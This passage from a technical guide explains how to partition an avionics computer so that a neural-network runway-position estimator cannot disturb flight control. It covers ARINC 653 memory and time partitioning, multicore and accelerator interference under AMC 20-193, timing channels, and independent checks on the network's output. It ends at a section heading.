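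Neural-network software often requests memory while it runs. Under ARINC 653 that memory has to come from the software's own region, and the developers have to show that the region can hold the weights, the images and all the intermediate results at once. Dubey, Karsai and Mahadevan dealt with a similar restriction in *A Component Model for Hard Real Time Systems*, when they adapted a general-purpose software framework to ARINC 653 services. The framework could normally create components on request, but their version had to create them all at start-up. Creating them at start-up also prevents fragmentation, in which free memory is split into pieces too small to use.

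ARINC 653 requires the system to block writes outside a partition's memory but does not require it to block reads, so compliance alone would not keep the camera images secret.

If a processor lacks a suitable memory management unit, software can provide some of the same protection. Rushby describes software fault isolation, in which a tool examines a program's machine code and adds a check before any memory access that it can't show to be safe. One implementation added about 4 per cent to running time. However, engineers have to analyse every program, whereas a memory management unit protects against all of them.

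### Devices and direct memory access

Processors operate most devices by reading and writing special memory addresses. The memory management unit can therefore reserve the camera's addresses for the network's partition, just as it reserves ordinary memory.

Two partitions can safely read the same sensor value, but if both can send commands to a device, one may leave it in a state that the other can't use. Rushby recommends giving such a device to a separate partition that handles requests from all the others. In the runway system, the maintenance log's partition handles these requests for the storage.

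Direct memory access can bypass all this protection, because a camera that writes images directly to memory may not go through the memory management unit. For example, the network's driver might reserve a 2.8-megabyte buffer for a colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels. If a wrong setting makes the camera send images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each one takes 6.2 megabytes and runs more than 3 megabytes past the end of the buffer. If flight control's data come next in memory, the camera overwrites them, even though no program has written to a forbidden address.

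An IOMMU prevents this by checking the device's accesses:

1. Before any partition runs, the kernel writes a table listing the memory that the camera may use.
2. The network's driver tells the camera where to put the next image.
3. The camera sends its data to memory, and each request carries an address and the camera's identity.
4. The IOMMU looks up the address in the camera's table. If the table permits the access, the data go through. If not, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault.

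The oversized image could still damage other data in the network's own region, but it could not reach flight control. This protection works only if the kernel sets up the table before the camera can start copying and no other software can change the table. The hardware must also be able to tell devices apart, because the IOMMU can't give the camera and another device different permissions if they appear under one identity.

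Rushby suggested simpler hardware methods for the same purpose, such as cutting or fixing some of a device's address lines so that it can reach only one block of memory. Green Hills Software says that the memory management unit and the IOMMU provide most of what a computer needs to partition its resources, but that partitioning time across several cores requires different techniques. An IOMMU controls where the camera writes, but the camera's transfers can still slow flight control by competing for access to memory.

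### A repeating schedule of windows

An ARINC 653 system schedules processor time in a repeating major frame. The integrator gives each partition one or more windows in the frame, each with a fixed start and length. Partitions have no priorities, so an urgent task in one partition can't take time from another partition.

The frame's length must be a multiple of every partition's period. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three partitions that need 1 ms every 5 ms, 2 ms every 6 ms and 3 ms every 10 ms. The shortest frame that works for all three is 30 ms, the least common multiple of 5, 6 and 10. In each frame, the partitions run six, five and three times respectively and use 6 + 10 + 9 = 25 ms, which leaves 5 ms free.

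At the end of a window, a timer interrupts the running program, and the kernel starts the next partition. This wastes time when a partition finishes early, because it can't hand the rest of its window to another. The alternative is to let the most urgent task run whenever it is ready, which uses the processor better but is harder to analyse. Rushby cites the Mars Pathfinder mission of 1997, which had communication failures because urgent tasks were left waiting for less urgent ones. The operating system included a remedy, but the engineers had not used it.

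Devices can also disturb the schedule. If the camera interrupts the processor during flight control's window to signal a new image, flight control loses a little time, even if the kernel only records the interrupt for later. A faulty camera might interrupt constantly. Rushby's solutions include blocking a device's interrupts until its own partition runs, or having the partition check the device for new data instead. The runway network's partition checks for a new image at the start of its window, so an image that arrives just after the check waits until the next window.

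### How old the runway image is when flight control uses it

The integrator chooses a 20 ms frame:

| Time in frame | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 ms | Flight control |
| 5 to 7 ms | Checker |
| 7 to 17 ms | Neural network |
| 17 to 19 ms | Maintenance log |
| 19 to 20 ms | Spare |

To keep the example small, the driver for the independent position source runs on another computer. The calculation also ignores the time needed to switch partitions and deliver messages.

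The network needs 60 ms of processor time for each inference, which estimates a position from one image. It gets one 10 ms window per frame, so each inference takes six windows. In the worst case, an image arrives just after the network's window opens at 7 ms, and the network starts processing it at 27 ms. The six windows open at 27, 47, 67, 87, 107 and 127 ms, and the last one closes at 137 ms, 110 ms after the inference began.

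The order of the other partitions determines how long the result waits. The second column below uses the original schedule. In the third, the checker runs from 0 to 2 ms and flight control runs from 2 to 7 ms.

| Event | Flight control first | Checker first |
|---|---|---|
| Image arrives | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| Inference starts | 27 ms | 27 ms |
| Inference finishes | 137 ms | 137 ms |
| Checker starts | 145 ms | 140 ms |
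| Checker finishes | 147 ms | 142 ms |
| Flight control starts | 160 ms | 142 ms |
| Flight control finishes | 165 ms | 147 ms |
| Age of the image | 165 − 7 = 158 ms | 147 − 7 = 140 ms |

In the original order, the checker finishes 2 ms after flight control's window has closed, so the result waits 13 ms for the next one. With the checker first, flight control starts as soon as the checker finishes. This removes the 13 ms wait and shortens the wait for the checker from 8 ms to 3 ms, saving 18 ms in total. Every partition still gets the same processor time.

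Moving the maintenance log and the spare millisecond to just before the network's window would save another 3 ms. But there would then be no spare time between the network's window and the checker's if the switch ran late.

A slightly slower network would add much more delay than these changes remove. An inference that needs 61 ms instead of 60 uses a seventh window, so its result reaches flight control 20 ms later. Developers therefore need to know the longest time an inference can take, not just the average.

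The figures of 158 and 140 ms apply the first time flight control uses a result. The network produces a new result every 120 ms, so flight control reuses each one in five more frames. In the last of these frames, the image can be 258 ms old in the original order, or 240 ms with the checker first. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels about 18 metres in 258 ms, so flight control has to allow for the aircraft's movement since the camera took the image.

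The figures also assume the camera supplies an image at least every 20 ms. At 30 images per second, the newest image could be 33 ms old when inference starts, which would add 13 ms to each figure.

### Processes and their deadlines

A partition can contain several processes, each with its own priority, and it creates them all during start-up. When the partition's window opens, the operating system runs the ready process with the highest priority. The network's partition might have one process that collects images and another that runs inference.

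The kernel pauses the inference at the end of each window and resumes it in the next. On systems that instead restart each partition from a standard state, a 60 ms inference would never finish unless its developers divided it into steps and saved the results after each step.

Each process can have a deadline, which ARINC 653 measures in elapsed time, not processor time. A developer who has only run the network on a dedicated computer, where inference takes 60 ms, may therefore set the limit too low. With a limit of 65 ms, an inference that starts at 27 ms in the aircraft's schedule reaches its deadline at 92 ms, after only 35 ms of processor time. The limit has to be at least 110 ms.

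If a process misses a deadline that the developer marked as "soft", the system typically records the miss and lets the process continue. If the deadline is "hard", the system has to take remedial action, which may mean stopping and restarting the process.

### Sampling and queuing ports

Partitions send each other messages through ports, and the integrator's tables determine which ports connect. A program names only its own port, so its code doesn't depend on where the other partition runs.

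A sampling port holds one message, and each new message replaces the last. This suits runway positions, because the checker needs the newest one. The integrator sets how often new messages should arrive. When the checker reads the port, the system reports whether the message is recent enough.

The system measures a message's age from when it reached the receiving port. In the original schedule, a position that arrives at 137 ms is 8 ms old by this measure when the checker reads it at 145 ms, but the image used to calculate it arrived 138 ms before that reading. The network therefore has to send the image's time with each position, and the checker should compare the position with an independent measurement from that time. If the checker used the latest measurement instead, a correct estimate could appear to be wrong by nearly 10 metres at landing speed. The network also supplies the timestamp,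 so the checker can't assume that the timestamp is correct either. It can detect a wrong timestamp only if the error makes the two positions differ by more than the checker allows.

Rushby describes Hermann Kopetz's proposal for making timestamps more useful, in which the sender states how long a value will remain accurate. If an oil temperature changes by at most 1 per cent of its range per second and has to be accurate to 0.5 per cent, each reading stays accurate for 500 ms. For values that change faster, such as altitude or a runway position, the sender adds what the receiver needs to estimate the current value. With altitude, for example, it also sends vertical speed.

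A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver takes them. It suits the checker's record of decisions, because each entry matters. But the queue can fill up if the maintenance log stops reading it. ARINC 653 lets a sender either wait for space or give up. If the checker waits, a failed log can block it and leave flight control without positions. The checker should give up at once and count the records it loses.

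For the same reason, Rushby advises against any design in which one partition calls another and waits for the answer. The caller should send a request, continue its work and look for a reply in a later window.

### Health monitoring and restart

The health monitor is the part of the operating system that responds to faults. If the network tries to write to flight control's memory, for example, the health monitor receives a memory-violation error. What happens next depends on the level of the error:

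- **Process.** An error such as division by zero goes to a handler written by the application's supplier. The handler can stop or restart the process, or restart its partition.
- **Partition.** For an error such as a failed start-up, the integrator's table says whether to stop or restart the partition.
- **Module.** An error such as a fault while switching partitions affects the whole computer, and the response may be to stop or restart everything.

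The integrator chooses some of these levels, and a bad choice can undo the partitioning. ARINC's example is a checksum error in one partition's stored software, which the integrator may classify as either a partition error or a module error. If the integrator chooses module error and the response is to stop the computer, a corrupted copy of the runway network will prevent flight control from starting.

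A partition can restart with a cold start, which loads everything again, or a warm start, which may keep data already in memory. For the network, a warm start could avoid reloading the weights, but it would also preserve any corruption in them. A cold start takes longer than it would on a separate computer because the partition runs only in its own windows. If the partition gets half the processor's time, loading that would take 4 seconds with the full processor takes about 8, which may be too long during a landing.

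The health monitor can also leave a partition idle. The partition's time windows stay in the schedule but go unused, so the other partitions run at the same times as before. Only an outside action, such as a reset or a power interruption, can restart the idle partition.

Health monitoring catches failures that break a rule of the operating system, so it does not catch a wrong runway position. ARINC also warns that a program can fail without reporting it, so designers may need independent timers. Even those can miss a failure. Rushby describes a runaway program on the Magellan spacecraft that did nothing except reset the timer meant to detect runaway programs. A better test of the network is whether new positions keep arriving at the checker.

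### Configuration tables

The integrator turns the requirements of all the partitions into tables that specify memory regions, time windows, ports and responses to faults. The operating system reads these tables, but application programs can't access them directly.

Krodel and Romanski (2007), in *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, treat the tables as a record of commitments between the companies involved. For example, the network's supplier agrees to work within 10 ms per frame, and the integrator agrees to provide that time. Krodel and Romanski also describe an extension that permits several schedules, with one active at a time. An integrator could use this to give the network more time during an approach than in cruise, but would have to repeat the timing calculation and tests for each schedule and for the switch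 between them.

At start-up, the operating system checks that every partition is present and has enough memory and port space. These checks find missing or conflicting configuration entries, but not valid entries that differ from what the designer intended.

### Typical errors and the tests that reveal them

Krodel and Romanski divide the early integration work into three stages. Engineers first test the operating system on the hardware, then each application alone with the share of resources it will have in the aircraft, and finally all the applications together. Some errors appear only at a particular stage, or only when engineers deliberately provoke them in a test.

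#### A wrong table entry

A configuration entry might connect the network's output to flight control instead of to the checker. Both ports exist and the message sizes match, so the start-up checks pass. A test with good positions may also pass, since flight control receives the positions it should. Testers can find the error by having the network send a position that the checker should reject and checking whether it reaches flight control's port.

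A wrong time limit is easier to notice. If the integrator expects a new position in every 20 ms frame, the checker's port will mark five of every six readings as too old, because the network produces a position only every sixth frame. Testers will miss the error if they replace the network with a simple program that answers in every frame.

#### An overrun into the next window

The timer should stop the network at 17 ms, but the switch may be late if the kernel is in the middle of an operation it can't interrupt. The maintenance log then loses the beginning of its window. To measure the delay, testers can replace the network with a program that never stops and makes the slowest kernel calls as often as possible, and record when every window starts. If the log sometimes starts at 17.3 ms, the schedule must allow for a 0.3 ms delay or the kernel's supplier must remove it.

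If an inference takes too long, the kernel still stops it on time, so the other partitions keep their windows and the only symptom is that the position arrives late.

A program that is stopped on time can still block others if it holds a resource they need. Rushby points out that the kernel could take a shared device away from an overrunning partition, but the device might be halfway through an operation and unusable. Testers should interrupt the AI component at many points and check that the other partitions can still use their devices.

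#### A shared buffer

If the checker has one input buffer for both the network's position and the independent measurement, the network can overwrite the measurement with its own position. The checker will then compare two copies of that position and accept it. Rushby's rule is to use a separate buffer for each pair of partitions that communicate.

Ordinary tests are likely to miss this error because the two positions normally agree. Testers should feed the checker two positions a kilometre apart. If it accepts them, one has probably overwritten the other.

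#### A restart loop

The network's 65 ms deadline can cause a restart loop. If the system restarts the inference after each missed deadline, no inference finishes and the checker never receives a position. The second stage of testing reveals this if the network runs in its real 10 ms windows, but not if it has a computer to itself, because it then passes. The error log for the loop shows a missed deadline at the same point in every attempt.

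Corrupted weights can make the whole partition restart repeatedly. Under ARINC 653, the partition's start-up code can read why the partition started, so it can tell a restart by the health monitor from a normal power-up and shut the partition down instead of letting it restart indefinitely. Testers can corrupt the weights on purpose, confirm that the partition becomes idle after the intended number of attempts, and check that flight control's timing doesn't change meanwhile.

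### Why conformance does not prove robust partitioning

An operating system can offer every call in ARINC 653 and still let one partition interfere with another. The 2005 edition of the standard warns against assuming that compliance ensures robust partitioning, and ARINC (2021) repeats the warning in its overview. The standard describes how programs use a partitioned system, but it doesn't set out all the hardware and software requirements for partitioning or explain how to implement it properly.

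The official tests have the same limit. SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 3A, Conformity Test Specifications* (2025) is a 599-page list of inputs and the responses a conforming system should give. Such tests can show that a program receives the correct status when it queries its partition, but not that the status will arrive on time when a faulty camera is flooding the processor with interrupts.

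The partition-management calls in the research system by Lefebvre and colleagues passed their tests on an emulated processor in 2026, but the researchers had not yet added time windows, communication between partitions or health monitoring. To check memory separation, they compared the planned addresses of each partition's program and data with the addresses in use. This confirms that the partitions stay in their own regions when they behave normally. An assessor would also want to see what happens when one partition tries to write into another's region. The researchers present the work as a first step and don't aim for certification.

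Evidence of robust partitioning has to come from proofs or reviews of the kernel, an analysis of every device that can reach memory, and tests with hostile programs on the aircraft's hardware. For the runway system, testers can measure flight control with the network's partition empty, then measure it again with that partition running a program that misuses everything it can reach. Flight control should produce the same results at the same times. Its results may well be identical while its timing changes slightly, because the hostile program can fill the processor's cache with its own data and force flight control to fetch its data again from slower memory.

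## Bounding interference through shared processors and accelerators

On a single core, partitions take turns, so one can delay another mainly through what it leaves in the cache. Most processors now have several cores, and an integrator would naturally give the runway network its own core. An inference could then finish in 60 ms instead of the 110 ms it takes in separate windows, but the network would also run during flight control's window and compete with it for the same memory.

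### Why fixed windows are not enough

Each core usually has small private caches for recently used data. The cores share a larger cache, an interconnect that carries their requests, and a memory controller that passes the requests to main memory. When flight control needs a value that isn't in any cache, its request may wait behind the network's requests.

The schedule still gives flight control 5 ms in every 20 ms frame, but it no longer determines how much work flight control can finish in that time. Suppose flight control takes 3.5 ms when the other cores are idle. It can tolerate a slowdown by a factor of at most 5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43. If interference slows it by a factor of 1.5, it needs 5.25 ms, and the kernel interrupts it before it finishes.

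A program's worst-case execution time is the longest time it can take on particular hardware. When several cores are active, this time depends on what the other cores are doing. An interference channel is a shared hardware resource through which one partition can change another's timing or behaviour, such as the shared cache, the interconnect or the memory controller.

A hypervisor doesn't remove the delays caused by hardware shared between cores. In *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns*, a study sponsored by the FAA, Andersson, Chaki and de Niz (2019) concluded that these delays break existing isolation techniques. Designers had built hypervisors mainly to maximize a machine's total throughput, which can make an individual program take longer in the worst case. The study called for more research on multicore isolation and for verified hypervisors.

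### What the regulators require

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), also numbered 20-193, give nearly identical guidance. It applies to processors with at least two active cores if the hardware or any of the software is Level A, B or C. Applicants may propose another method.

Both regulators define robust partitioning in two parts. Robust resource partitioning has three conditions:

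- No partition can corrupt another's code, data or input and output.
- No partition can use more than its allocation of shared resources.
- If hardware that only one partition uses fails, the failure can't harm the others.

Robust time partitioning means that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. Flight control may therefore slow down when the network runs, as long as it always finishes within 5 ms.

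A memory management unit helps with the first resource condition, but it doesn't limit how often a partition accesses its permitted memory, so the network could still use too much of the memory controller's capacity.

For the runway system, the regulators' procedure would look like this:

1. **Identify the channels.** Engineers list everything that the cores, camera and accelerator share, including caches, memory and devices.
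2. **Mitigate the interference.** They choose a way to limit each channel that can affect the software, such as reserving part of the cache for flight control. They then verify that it works.
3. **Measure execution times.** They test on the actual processor in its final configuration, because a simulation may not reproduce the manufacturer's undocumented mechanisms.
4. **Allocate resources.** They check that the combined worst-case demand of all the programs doesn't exceed what the processor and its interconnect can supply.
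5. **Handle errors.** They work out what failures inside the processor could do and how to contain them. This may require a "safety net" outside the processor, such as an independent monitor that detects when flight control has stopped sending commands.

If the processor has robust partitioning, suppliers can test their programs and determine worst-case execution times separately. Otherwise, they can do this only for programs that are protected from interference in some other way, and must test the rest with all the programs running. Without either protection, an integrator might have to repeat the flight control program's timing tests every time the network is retrained.

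If no software on the processor is above Level C, applicants can skip the interference analysis unless the safety assessment requires robust partitioning, but they have to test all the software together. The runway system doesn't qualify because flight control is Level A.

#### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance doesn't cover systems that move programs between cores at run time. Linux normally does this, so an integrator who runs the network on Linux would have to fix its tasks to particular cores or justify another arrangement. Switching between a few configurations that engineers have already verified may be acceptable.

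It also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs several streams of instructions at once. The FAA says that industry and regulators don't yet know enough about certifying it, while EASA says only that the issue isn't specific to multicore processors. The simplest solution is to turn the feature off.

Some cores, including those connected only by conventional avionics data buses, are exempt from the objectives because they don't interfere with one another in the relevant way. A graphics processor can also be exempt, but not if it shares memory or a cache with the other cores, as it does in many compact AI computers.

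#### Questions for the first review

The regulators specify what applicants must show but not how, so Sharp, Standish and colleagues (*Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, 2026) held workshops to agree on what each objective means and what an assessor should ask at each stage of a project. The team works for British and Dutch defence and aerospace organisations and drew mainly on its experience of assessing military projects.

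Several of their questions for the planning review would be useful for the runway system:

- Do some cores get faster access to memory than others? If so, flight control could be slower on one core than on another.
- How will the designers turn off unused cores, and how will they know if one starts again?
- Has anyone measured how the chip behaves under load, and can the regulator see the results? Manufacturers may release such information only under a confidentiality agreement.
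- Which delays do the engineers expect when several cores request the same resource?

Sharp and colleagues recommend planning the interference analysis early and updating the plan throughout the project. They warn assessors not to treat a job aid as a mere checklist. They also acknowledge that engineers have questioned whether robust partitioning is possible at all on multicore processors, so an applicant's claim to have achieved it needs particularly good evidence.

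### Measured slowdowns

Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, tested three chips that can reserve parts of a shared cache for particular cores. They ran computer-vision programs on one core while a program on another core accessed memory as intensively as possible.

The table shows the largest slowdowns for a program that tracks objects in 640 by 480 video on the Rockchip RK3568, a four-core embedded processor. Each cell also shows how long flight control would take if its 3.5 ms running time grew by the same factor.

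| What the other core does | Whole cache shared | Half reserved for tracking | A quarter reserved for tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads memory | 1.28 (4.48 ms) | 1.08 (3.78 ms) | 1.17 (4.10 ms) |
| Loads data into the cache in advance | 1.44 (5.04 ms) | 1.34 (4.69 ms) | 1.55 (5.43 ms) |
| Writes memory | 1.59 (5.57 ms) | 1.63 (5.71 ms) | 2.80 (9.80 ms) |

Reserving half the cache would bring flight control back within its 5 ms window in the second row but not the third. Large writes can bypass the shared cache on these chips, and reserving cache space doesn't reduce competition at the memory controller. With only a quarter of the cache, the tracking program probably also had to fetch more of its data from main memory.

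On the Rockchip RK3588, the same program slowed by a factor of at most 1.10, which would bring flight control's execution time to 3.85 ms. That chip has six times as much shared cache, and its cores have an extra private cache. Engineers therefore can't use measurements from one chip to justify using another, even one from the same manufacturer.

Programs that fitted mostly in private caches hardly slowed down on the RK3588, which is a good reason to keep flight control's program and data small. Testers should also try interfering programs with a range of data sizes, because when the cores shared the whole cache, the slowdown often peaked once the interfering program's data roughly filled it and fell when the program used more.

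These figures are not safe limits for the runway system, because flight control uses memory differently from a tracking program and the interference came from only one other core. Testing also measures only the largest slowdown that occurred, and a worse combination of requests may be possible.

Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, tested matrix multiplication, the main calculation in most neural networks, on a small four-core computer, the Raspberry Pi 4. The calculation ran every 100 ms and had to finish within 30 ms. It met every deadline when it ran alone but missed about half of them when a second program was writing heavily to memory. Pausing the second program when it used too much processor time eliminated the misses.

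This result is harder to interpret because Khelassi and colleagues describe the two programs as running on different cores in one place and on the same core in another. If they shared a core, some of the delay came from waiting for processor time. The remedy is also too slow for flight control because the monitor checked for overuse only every 50 ms, ten times the length of flight control's window.

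### What neural networks and accelerators add

Neural networks tend to generate a lot of memory traffic. If the runway network has 100 megabytes of weights and they don't fit in the cache, it must read them from main memory for every image. Over a 60 ms inference, that averages about 1.7 gigabytes per second, not counting the image and intermediate results. Khelassi and colleagues also found that multiplying long, narrow matrices, which is common in language models, caused many more accesses to the shared cache.

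Designers often run neural networks on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), because it does the necessary calculations much faster than an ordinary core. Many accelerators read and write main memory directly and schedule their own work. The kernel can interrupt the network's program at the end of its time window, but the accelerator may continue with work it has already received.

#### How much a GPU can delay a processor core

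*Ripple* (2026) measured this interference on the GB10, an Nvidia chip whose processor cores and GPU share main memory. A program on the processor cores read about 150 gigabytes per second when the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own cache, but only about 85 when the GPU had to fetch its data from main memory. In a separate test, fetching a value took an average of 126.1 nanoseconds without GPU traffic and 283.7 with it.

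*PairSight* (2026) gives a simple formula for estimating what such delays do to a calculation on a GPU. The same reasoning can give a rough estimate for flight control:

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

Here, T_compute is the time spent calculating, N_miss is the number of requests that go to main memory, L_base is the normal time per request, and Q_shared is the extra wait caused by other programs. On the GB10, L_base is about 126 nanoseconds and Q_shared is about 158 nanoseconds.

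Memory requests therefore take about 2.25 times as long as usual. If flight control normally spends 1.2 ms of its 3.5 ms waiting for memory, that wait grows to 2.7 ms and the total reaches the 5 ms limit. If it normally waits longer than 1.2 ms, it misses its deadline. These are average delays, so the worst case would be longer.

A program that rarely uses main memory may suffer no interference. In tests for *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), machine-learning accelerators had no observable effect on an elevator controller that mostly performed calculations. Engineers therefore need to measure the memory use of both the flight-control software and the neural network.

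#### Types of accelerator

Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and at Airbus examined how the multicore guidance applies to accelerators. Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*, distinguish four types by how they connect to the rest of the chip:

| Type | How it works | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | It is part of a core and uses that core's path to memory | Whatever the core itself can delay |
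| Passive | It waits for requests from the cores and doesn't access shared memory itself | Other programs that use the accelerator |
| Semi-active | A core starts it, and it then reads and writes shared memory | Any program that uses the same memory |
| Active | It runs independently and generates many memory requests, as GPUs do | Any program that uses the same memory |

An accelerator's type can depend on how a chip designer connects it. Nvidia's Deep Learning Accelerator, for example, is passive in one arrangement and semi-active in another. Its design is public, so engineers can inspect it. Lesage and colleagues found little documentation for the neural processor in NXP's i.MX 8M Plus chip, so an applicant would have to learn more by measuring it.

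GPUs are difficult to analyse because manufacturers don't usually publish how their schedulers assign work. If two applications use a GPU at once, engineers may be unable to tell which one will cause a particular memory request. Lesage and colleagues therefore treat the GPU as a single source of interference, which is valid only if one application uses it at a time. For instance, the runway network shouldn't share its GPU with the cockpit displays.

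Dividing the GPU's cores between applications isn't enough to avoid this restriction. *PairSight* tested about 7,700 pairs of neural-network operations on a GPU divided this way and found that the operations in a pair still interfered with each other, mainly through the shared cache and main memory.

Some software for running neural networks moves an operation to a CPU core if the accelerator doesn't support it. A small change to the network could add such an operation and give that core work that the schedule doesn't allow for.

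Even the IOMMU can cause delays when several devices need it to check their requests at once. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) found that this competition made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long on one Arm design. Engineers therefore have to list the IOMMU as an interference channel.

### The Intel and Daedalean reference design

Intel and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, have published a design for running neural networks on a certifiable aircraft computer. The design combines a four-core Intel processor with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. According to Future Transport News, it can process four camera streams at six images per second each.

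Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Future of Avionics* reports that developers may have to disable up to three cores of a four-core processor to get it certified, because they can't control the interactions between cores well enough. Manufacturers often keep the details of their shared caches secret, which makes those interactions harder to analyze. Intel supplies a package of evidence about its processor to help with this.

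Flaherty's *Avionics design uses ML* describes how the design keeps all four cores in use. Daedalean wrote Vyper, a hypervisor of about 1,500 lines of code that fixes each partition to one core and follows a schedule set before the system runs. Vyper gives each partition its own memory and part of the shared cache, and an IOMMU assigns devices to partitions. Partitions communicate through queues that engineers set up in advance, and the system doesn't use interrupts.

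Daedalean's first products advise pilots. The company partitioned every resource to simplify testing and allow for a possible move to Level B, though certification up to Level C didn't require it.

The design follows the regulators' approach closely, but neither article gives measured slowdowns. Pradhan and colleagues point out that Intel's cache controls target average performance and that earlier research found they were not always effective. The cores also still share the memory controller when cache space is reserved. An integrator who wanted to run Level A flight control on this design would therefore need worst-case measurements with the actual network and deliberately disruptive programs on the other cores.

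### Comparing the options

The runway system's designers have four main ways to protect flight control, which they can combine:

| Option | What it prevents | What can still interfere | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache partitioning | The network replacing flight control's data in the shared cache | The interconnect and memory controller | Less cache for each program |
| Bandwidth limits | The network sending more than a set amount of memory traffic | Traffic within the limit, and any accelerator the limit doesn't cover | A slower network |
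| A dedicated accelerator with its own memory | Most of the network's traffic in shared memory | Images, results and the accelerator's driver | Extra hardware |
| A separate computer | Competition inside flight control's processor | The connection between the computers | More weight, power and wiring |

**Cache partitioning** alone is unlikely to be enough on the RK3568. It would be enough if the network behaved like the programs in the first two rows of the earlier table, but neural networks also write many intermediate results, and reserving cache didn't protect the tracking program from heavy writing.

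**Bandwidth limits** address the memory controller directly. In one common method, the kernel counts each core's memory requests over a short period and pauses the core if it uses up its allowance. This count leaves out requests from a GPU, and *Ripple* found that the GB10 offered few useful controls. Limiting the GPU's clock speed had too little effect, and changing priorities didn't alter the GPU's share of memory bandwidth. Using only 16 of the GPU's 48 groups of cores reduced its traffic by just 8 per cent.

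Chips designed for this purpose can do much better. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (2025) describes a research chip with hardware that regulates traffic and divides memory and cache. Uncontrolled interference made a time-critical task take 225 times as long, but with these controls it ran as fast as it did alone. A 3.5 ms task slowed that much would take almost 0.8 seconds. However, a research chip doesn't come with the evidence that a certified product needs.

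A dedicated accelerator can avoid most of the interference if it keeps the network's weights and intermediate results in its own memory. The processor then only sends it images and receives positions. Sending one 2.8-megabyte image every 120 ms requires only about 23 megabytes per second. Engineers still have to check that each image arrives in pieces small enough not to delay flight control's requests.

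Running the neural network on a separate computer makes isolation easiest to argue, because the network and flight control no longer share a cache or a memory controller. It also gives up much of the savings that integrated modular avionics was meant to provide. It can still be worthwhile if the extra weight and power are a smaller burden than proving that a complicated shared chip is safe.

A schedule can also keep the network from running at the same time as critical software. If the kernel pauses the network for the first 7 ms of every 20 ms frame, while flight control and the checker run, the network has 13 ms left in each frame. A 60 ms inference then takes four full windows and 8 ms of a fifth. It finishes 88 ms after it starts, compared with 110 ms in the single-core schedule.

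This is a good choice for the runway system if the network runs on an ordinary core. If the network runs on a GPU, it works only if the kernel can stop the GPU or the software gives the GPU pieces of work that always finish before flight control's next window. If the designers can't show either, a dedicated accelerator with its own memory is safer.

### Timing channels and time protection

A delay that is harmless to safety can still reveal information. If one partition's memory use changes with the data it processes, those changes may affect how quickly another partition runs. Andersson and colleagues point out that one virtual machine can detect another's activity this way because both use the same cache. This is a covert channel, since it carries information without any permitted connection between the two.

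The runway network's images are unlikely to be secret on an airliner, but they could be on a military aircraft. Researchers working on seL4 call the defence against these leaks time protection. Its aim is to stop one partition's activity from affecting how long another's work takes. On a single core, this requires three main measures:

- The kernel divides shared caches between partitions and separates its own data in the same way.
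- At each switch, it clears the core's private caches and other stored traces of the previous partition.
- It makes every switch take the same amount of time, because clearing the core could otherwise take longer after some partitions than others.

These measures aren't enough when partitions run on several cores at once, because the partitions still compete for the interconnect and main memory. Designers must then either run the partitions at different times or use hardware that gives each one a fixed share of memory bandwidth, whether or not the others use theirs. An ordinary limit on the neural network's memory bandwidth may protect flight control's deadline, but flight control's delay can still vary with how much bandwidth the network uses within that limit.

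Time protection uses some processor time at each switch and leaves each partition with less cache. If clearing the core and waiting adds 0.1 ms to a switch, five switches in a 20 ms frame use 2.5 per cent of the processor's time. The slowdown from losing cache space depends on the program and the chip. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, with another core writing heavily, the tracking program slowed by a factor of 1.63 with half the cache and 2.80 with a quarter.

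seL4's proofs don't yet cover timing leaks. Extending them to do so depends on knowing everything in the processor that can affect timing, which manufacturers may not document. Until that evidence exists for the chosen chip, a designer who must keep the camera images secret should put the network on a separate computer.

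## Checking the AI component's output before anything acts on it

A partitioned runway network can still send a wrong position over its permitted channel, so the checker has to catch the error. How many errors it can catch depends on what it can compare the position with.

### Three kinds of guard

The simplest guard checks only the message. It rejects a message of the wrong length, a value that isn't a number, an old timestamp or a position far from any runway. It can also reject a position that is impossibly far from the last one. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels about 8 metres in the 120 ms between two of the network's positions, so a jump of 50 metres has to be an error. Such checks take little code, and evaluators can examine all of it. The censor in Rushby's 1981 encryption device was a guard of this kind. But such a guard can miss a wrong position that is still plausible,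 such as one 30 metres to the side of the centreline, if the error grows slowly enough that no single jump is impossible.

Comparing the output with an independent source catches many of these errors, but the check has to allow for normal disagreement. Suppose the satellite receiver is accurate to 5 metres and the network, when it works properly, to 3 metres. Two good measurements can then differ by 8 metres, so a tighter limit will cause false alarms. With a limit of 8 metres, the network's position can be 13 metres wrong and still pass if the receiver is 5 metres off in the same direction, so flight control has to tolerate an error of 13 metres.

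The independent source may also be missing where the network is most useful. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) presents camera navigation as a complement to satellite navigation, particularly where satellite signals are poor or unavailable. In those places, the checker has no reliable satellite position to compare with the network's.

A safety monitor checks the aircraft's movement rather than the AI component's message. For example, if the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the runway, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup, whatever caused the drift. It can therefore catch an error that passed the other checks, once that error starts to move the aircraft. It can't respond to hazards that nobody wrote a limit for, such as a vehicle on the runway. It also needs a backup that works in the situation and enough time for the backup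 to act.

### Simplex and ASTM F3269

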